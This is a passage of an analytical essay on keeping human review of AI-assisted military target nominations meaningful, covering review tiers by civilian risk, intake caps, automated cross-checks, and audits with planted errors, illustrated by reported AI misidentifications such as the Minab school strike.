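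Lighter human review is safe only if someone keeps checking that the software performs well enough to justify it, and it is unclear whether anyone is. The Government Accountability Office asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about its guidelines for responsible AI, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and four said their system's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, a project whose officials can't say who will monitor its system shouldn't qualify for lighter review.

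#### Which position is right

Every nomination should meet the same standard of certainty, but the checks should depend on how it could be wrong. The reviewer may need to question the analyst's assumptions when a person nominates a target, and needs evidence that the software didn't use when a machine does. Lighter review makes sense when the software performs a single, well-defined check, such as matching coordinates against a list, and its performance on that check has been measured.

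It doesn't make sense to use a program's track record to set the level of human review for the decision to strike. Under British doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, a legal adviser says whether a force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser says whether it should. In the article's example, the enemy commander in a compound is a lawful target, but he is also talking to a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. A program's record with images, however good, has no bearing on whether to end those talks by killing him. The article calls for allied governments to agree now, before the software is fully built in, on which judgments people must keep.

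### Designing the review

#### Labels and raw evidence

During the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components connected to a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look. An analyst had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The Moderate Voice's *A False AI Report Nearly Started a War With China* gives this account, summarizing CNN.

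The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Readers can recognize a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but in the standard format it looks like the work of an intelligence service. People can easily lose a document's label when copying from it, so it is safer to attach the label to the claim: "Cargo inferred by a chatbot from the manifest, not confirmed." The label should also name the tool, because "AI" covers both software that a military has tested on targets and a general chatbot not built for the job.

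Nobody should count an AI model's output as a new source. A manifest and a report about it are one source. Similarly, if one model detects a truck in an image and another describes it, that is still one observation. Asking a third model to look at the same image may expose a labeling mistake, but it can't show where the truck is now.

A reviewer still has to check the material that a label flags. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, described on Democracy Now! a case in which a language model working with Arabic mistook something like the word "payment" for "payload", which put people on a targeting list. Someone caught that error. An English summary of the message would have read normally, so a reviewer could have found the mistake only by checking the Arabic. A team that reviews translated messages therefore needs a reader of the original language on every shift.

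If a summary contains 12 factual sentences and each takes a minute to trace to its source, tracing them all takes up most of a 14.4-minute review. War on the Rocks raises the general problem that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. To reduce this work, the software should link each sentence to the report or image behind it and remove sentences that have no link. Reviewers who are still short of time should trace the claims that would change the decision if they were false, such as what the object is, where it is, what people now use it for, and who is nearby.

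#### Depth by likely civilian harm

Reviewers can't spend the same time on everything, so the likely harm to civilians should decide who gets the minutes. This is one way to fit 1,000 nominations into the team's 14,400 minutes:

| Level | Typical nomination | Number | Reviewer minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Military equipment in open country | 700 | 7 | 4,900 |
| Standard | Building inside a guarded base | 220 | 20 | 4,400 |
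| Full | Any person, or anything in or beside a town | 80 | 60 (two reviewers) | 4,800 |

That comes to 14,100 minutes. The remaining 300 minutes allow half-hour reviews of ten light cases, chosen at random. The plan leaves no time for breaks, so a real team of this size could handle about 750 nominations of the same mix. Reviewing 5,000 would require about 98 reviewers, again without breaks.

The sorting is the weak point, because a school that software places in "open country" gets seven minutes of review. War on the Rocks calls a similar danger the "triage trap", in which the software's early sorting determines which options a commander sees. Every nomination should therefore start at the full level of review, and a reviewer should have to record a reason for moving it down, such as a recent image showing no houses. Any reviewer should be able to move a nomination back up.

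The ten daily random reviews check whether cases are sorted correctly. If 2 percent of the cases assigned to light review don't belong there, a day's sample has an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a week's sample of 70 has a 76 percent chance. A day without a misplaced case is therefore weak evidence that the sorting works, but a month without one would be good evidence.

The levels also have to be mandatory, because review gives little protection if a command can drop it just before a major operation. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that review by a civilian-harm team had become routine, but not mandatory, before the war with Iran. The team didn't review the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because somebody had decided not to involve it in planning the command's largest operation in years.

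Sending the file to a more senior officer doesn't by itself give it more review. Shanahan told the CFR audience that a component commander, usually a three-star officer, relies on the staff's judgment, and that the conversation about a target may be very brief. Staff have to spend the minutes in the table examining the evidence before that conversation.

#### A minimum time

Feldstein asked whether 70 seconds or a couple of minutes is enough for meaningful review. That depends on what the reviewer has to do, so a command can find out by timing careful reviewers while they open the image, read its date, look at the surroundings and write down an answer. If none of them finishes a light review in under four minutes, the software should send back any approval that took less. An approval that took longer may still be careless, so the minimum is more useful for catching rushed reviews than for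 defining an adequate one.

#### A cap on intake

With the mix in the table, a nomination takes 14.1 minutes to review on average. Ten reviewers can handle about 42 an hour, but if three are ill, the remaining seven can handle only about 30. The cap should therefore depend on how many reviewers are actually working. If there is no cap, reviews get shorter when nominations exceed capacity, usually without anyone having decided that they should.

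A cap will make commanders lose valid targets, and they will object to that, but it also makes them choose among targets. Shanahan says that in every American war, after about two weeks of working through the deliberate target list, commanders start hearing demands for more targets. He questions the boast of hitting 1,000 a day, since ten might be enough if they were the right ten. He used to think AI would give analysts more time for review, but he is no longer sure because the pressure to do more has become so intense.

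Some of the time AI saves can go back into human review. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in a television interview that tasks which once took 50 people two weeks now take one person four hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work fell from 4,000 hours to 4. Putting 1 percent of the savings into checking would allow about 80 half-hour reviews. Sankar's figure may describe the best case, but even a tenth of that saving would leave plenty of time for review.

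A cap on nominations needs a few rules to work. Each building should count separately, or units will put a whole compound in one nomination. Nominations above the cap should expire when their observations become too old, so that nobody works through a stale backlog when few new ones are coming in. Troops under attack shouldn't have to wait for a place in the queue. The software shouldn't choose by itself which nominations to leave out, because its confidence score doesn't measure how much a target matters.

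### Software that checks targets

After the strike in Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that the function looks for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that "human review may have missed". The person said it had already caught some anomalies.

That is encouraging, but to judge the function, a reviewer would need to know how many targets it had examined, how many of its flags were right, and how many errors it had missed. Any connection between the person and Palantir would also matter.

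Sankar rejects the report that staff relied too heavily on Maven and thinks human error was the likely cause. According to Asianet Newsable, he confirmed that Palantir had built AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". Since Palantir had earlier disclaimed responsibility for finding flaws in the intelligence, the contract should now say which flaws the software looks for and who is responsible for those it misses. Otherwise Central Command's staff may again expect the software to do more than it does, with better reason now that it checks more of the work.

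#### Comparing targets with public maps

Targeting experts cited by The Decoder propose a simpler check, in which software flags targets that don't match public maps. Shanahan has suggested this too, though he didn't know whether Maven's data included such maps.

Reviewing the flags takes little staff time even if most of them are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 nominated buildings have become civilian, and the map labels 7 of them correctly. Suppose it also labels 50 military buildings as civilian, perhaps because it still shows shops that closed years ago. The software will raise 57 flags, and only about one in eight will be right. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 28.5 hours, or about four hours for each civilian building found. Few other checks are likely to find these errors in so little time.

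Reviewers who see seven false flags for every real one will be tempted to dismiss them all. The command should therefore show them the tally, so they know that about one flag in eight marks a school or a similar site. Checking flags more carefully will not reveal the three civilian buildings that the map missed.

#### Keeping the checker independent

A machine checker can make the same mistake that appears in the file it checks. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that, in tests published in November 2026, many general AI models marked the school in Minab as a military target from satellite images taken as recently as 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 69 percent of trials, counting every trial in which its box covered the building or its marked point fell inside the outline, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's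 Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The tests didn't examine Maven's new function, but they show that a recent image isn't enough, because a model can misread it.

The checker should have other evidence, such as maps, directories and local-language websites, and should preferably use a different model. It should also answer a different question. War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a permanent "red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. For example, the checker could look for the best evidence that a building is civilian, link to each item, and give its answer to a person. Some objections will be silly, but a reviewer can dismiss those quickly after seeing the evidence.

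The automated checker should be able to hold a target but never clear one, because a mistaken hold loses the command some time, while a mistaken clearance would lead to a strike. It should run after the reviewer has recorded an answer, because a reviewer who has already seen "no problems found" has less reason to examine the target.

Even a good software checker may erode reviewers' skills over time. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports researchers' warnings that operators become less able to catch AI's mistakes when it does the analysis for long enough. A command can guard against this by having each reviewer work through one nomination in 20 from the raw evidence, with the software's conclusions hidden. These reviews would also provide some of the comparison between people and machines that nobody has published.

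### Signs that review has become nominal

Review becomes nominal when people still complete the approval step but no longer change the result. An inspector can't prove this from any single number but can learn a lot from the logs.

An approval rate is much more useful alongside an estimate of how many nominations are wrong. If a sample suggests that 50 in 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers approve 99.5 percent, they reject only 5 in 1,000. Even if all 5 are wrong, the reviewers have caught only 10 percent of the errors.

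An average review time can hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who spends one minute on each of 90 files and 51 minutes on each of 10 others averages six minutes per file. The inspector should ask for the full distribution of review times and a record of what the reviewer opened. If approvals speed up in the last two hours of each shift, the team is probably too small or too tired. Review time is not evidence of a proper check if nobody opened the original image.

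Reviewers can override the system by rejecting a recommendation or dismissing a warning. Suppose colleagues who handle the same kind of target reject 6 percent of recommendations, and one reviewer has rejected none in 100. If that reviewer rejected at the same rate, the chance of this happening would be 0.94^100, or about 0.2 percent. The reviewer may have had an easy batch, so the next step is to check the files before accusing anyone. If staff dismiss nearly every warning, the command needs to find out whether the warnings are bad or nobody reads them.

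The best measure of human review is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Any file planted in the normal queue must carry a hidden block that stops it from reaching the officer who approves strikes. A named person should confirm each day that all planted files have been removed from the system. If a command can't guarantee these safeguards, it should run the test on a separate copy of the system.

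#### A worked audit

Suppose auditors plant 60 errors over a week in which reviewers see 7,000 nominations. That is fewer than one file in a hundred, so the errors are about as hard to expect as real ones would be. The reviewers catch 42 of them, or 70 percent. With only 60 cases, luck could have moved the result, and the usual 95 percent interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60) = 0.70 ± 0.12

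or roughly 58 to 82 percent. A commander who says that reviewers catch 80 percent could still be right, but one who says 90 percent is almost certainly wrong. To halve the width of the interval, the auditors would need four times as many planted errors, which they could collect in a month at the same rate.

The total may hide the most important result. Suppose the auditors planted 20 errors of each of these types:

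| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Coordinates that don't match the image | 19 of 20 |
| Civilian truck labeled as a launcher | 15 of 20 |
| Building whose use has changed | 8 of 20 |

Reviewers are excellent at finding clerical errors but miss most buildings that have changed hands. With only twenty cases, the true detection rate for these buildings could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent, but even 60 percent would be poor for the kind of error that led to the strike in Minab. More time with the same file probably wouldn't help much, so the command should require a new observation of how people use each building.

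The audit can also set the cap. If 5 percent of nominations are wrong and reviewers miss 30 percent of errors, 1,000 nominations a day lead to 15 wrong approvals. A command that had planned on 10 would have to cut its intake to

10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.30) = 667

until the catch rate improves. Each file would then get about 21.6 minutes instead of 14.4, which may itself help. A cautious command would use the lower end of the interval, 58 percent, and accept only 476. It should choose the formula before it sees the result, because nobody wants to cut intake in the middle of a campaign.

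Planted errors are a limited test because auditors can plant only mistakes they have thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognize the auditors' style. Using real past errors helps, as does having an outside team check a random sample of approved files from the beginning. Amy McAuliffe, the former CIA official, told the CFR audience that best practice is to have a different unit assess the damage from a strike than the one that carried it out. Likewise, the unit that conducts the review should not be the one that audits it.

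Some failures will become apparent only after a strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article by Brian Hudson, criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Commanders would resist, with some reason, a rule that shut down the whole system during a war. They would more readily accept a mandatory hold on only the type of target involved in the failure, such as buildings with outdated records.
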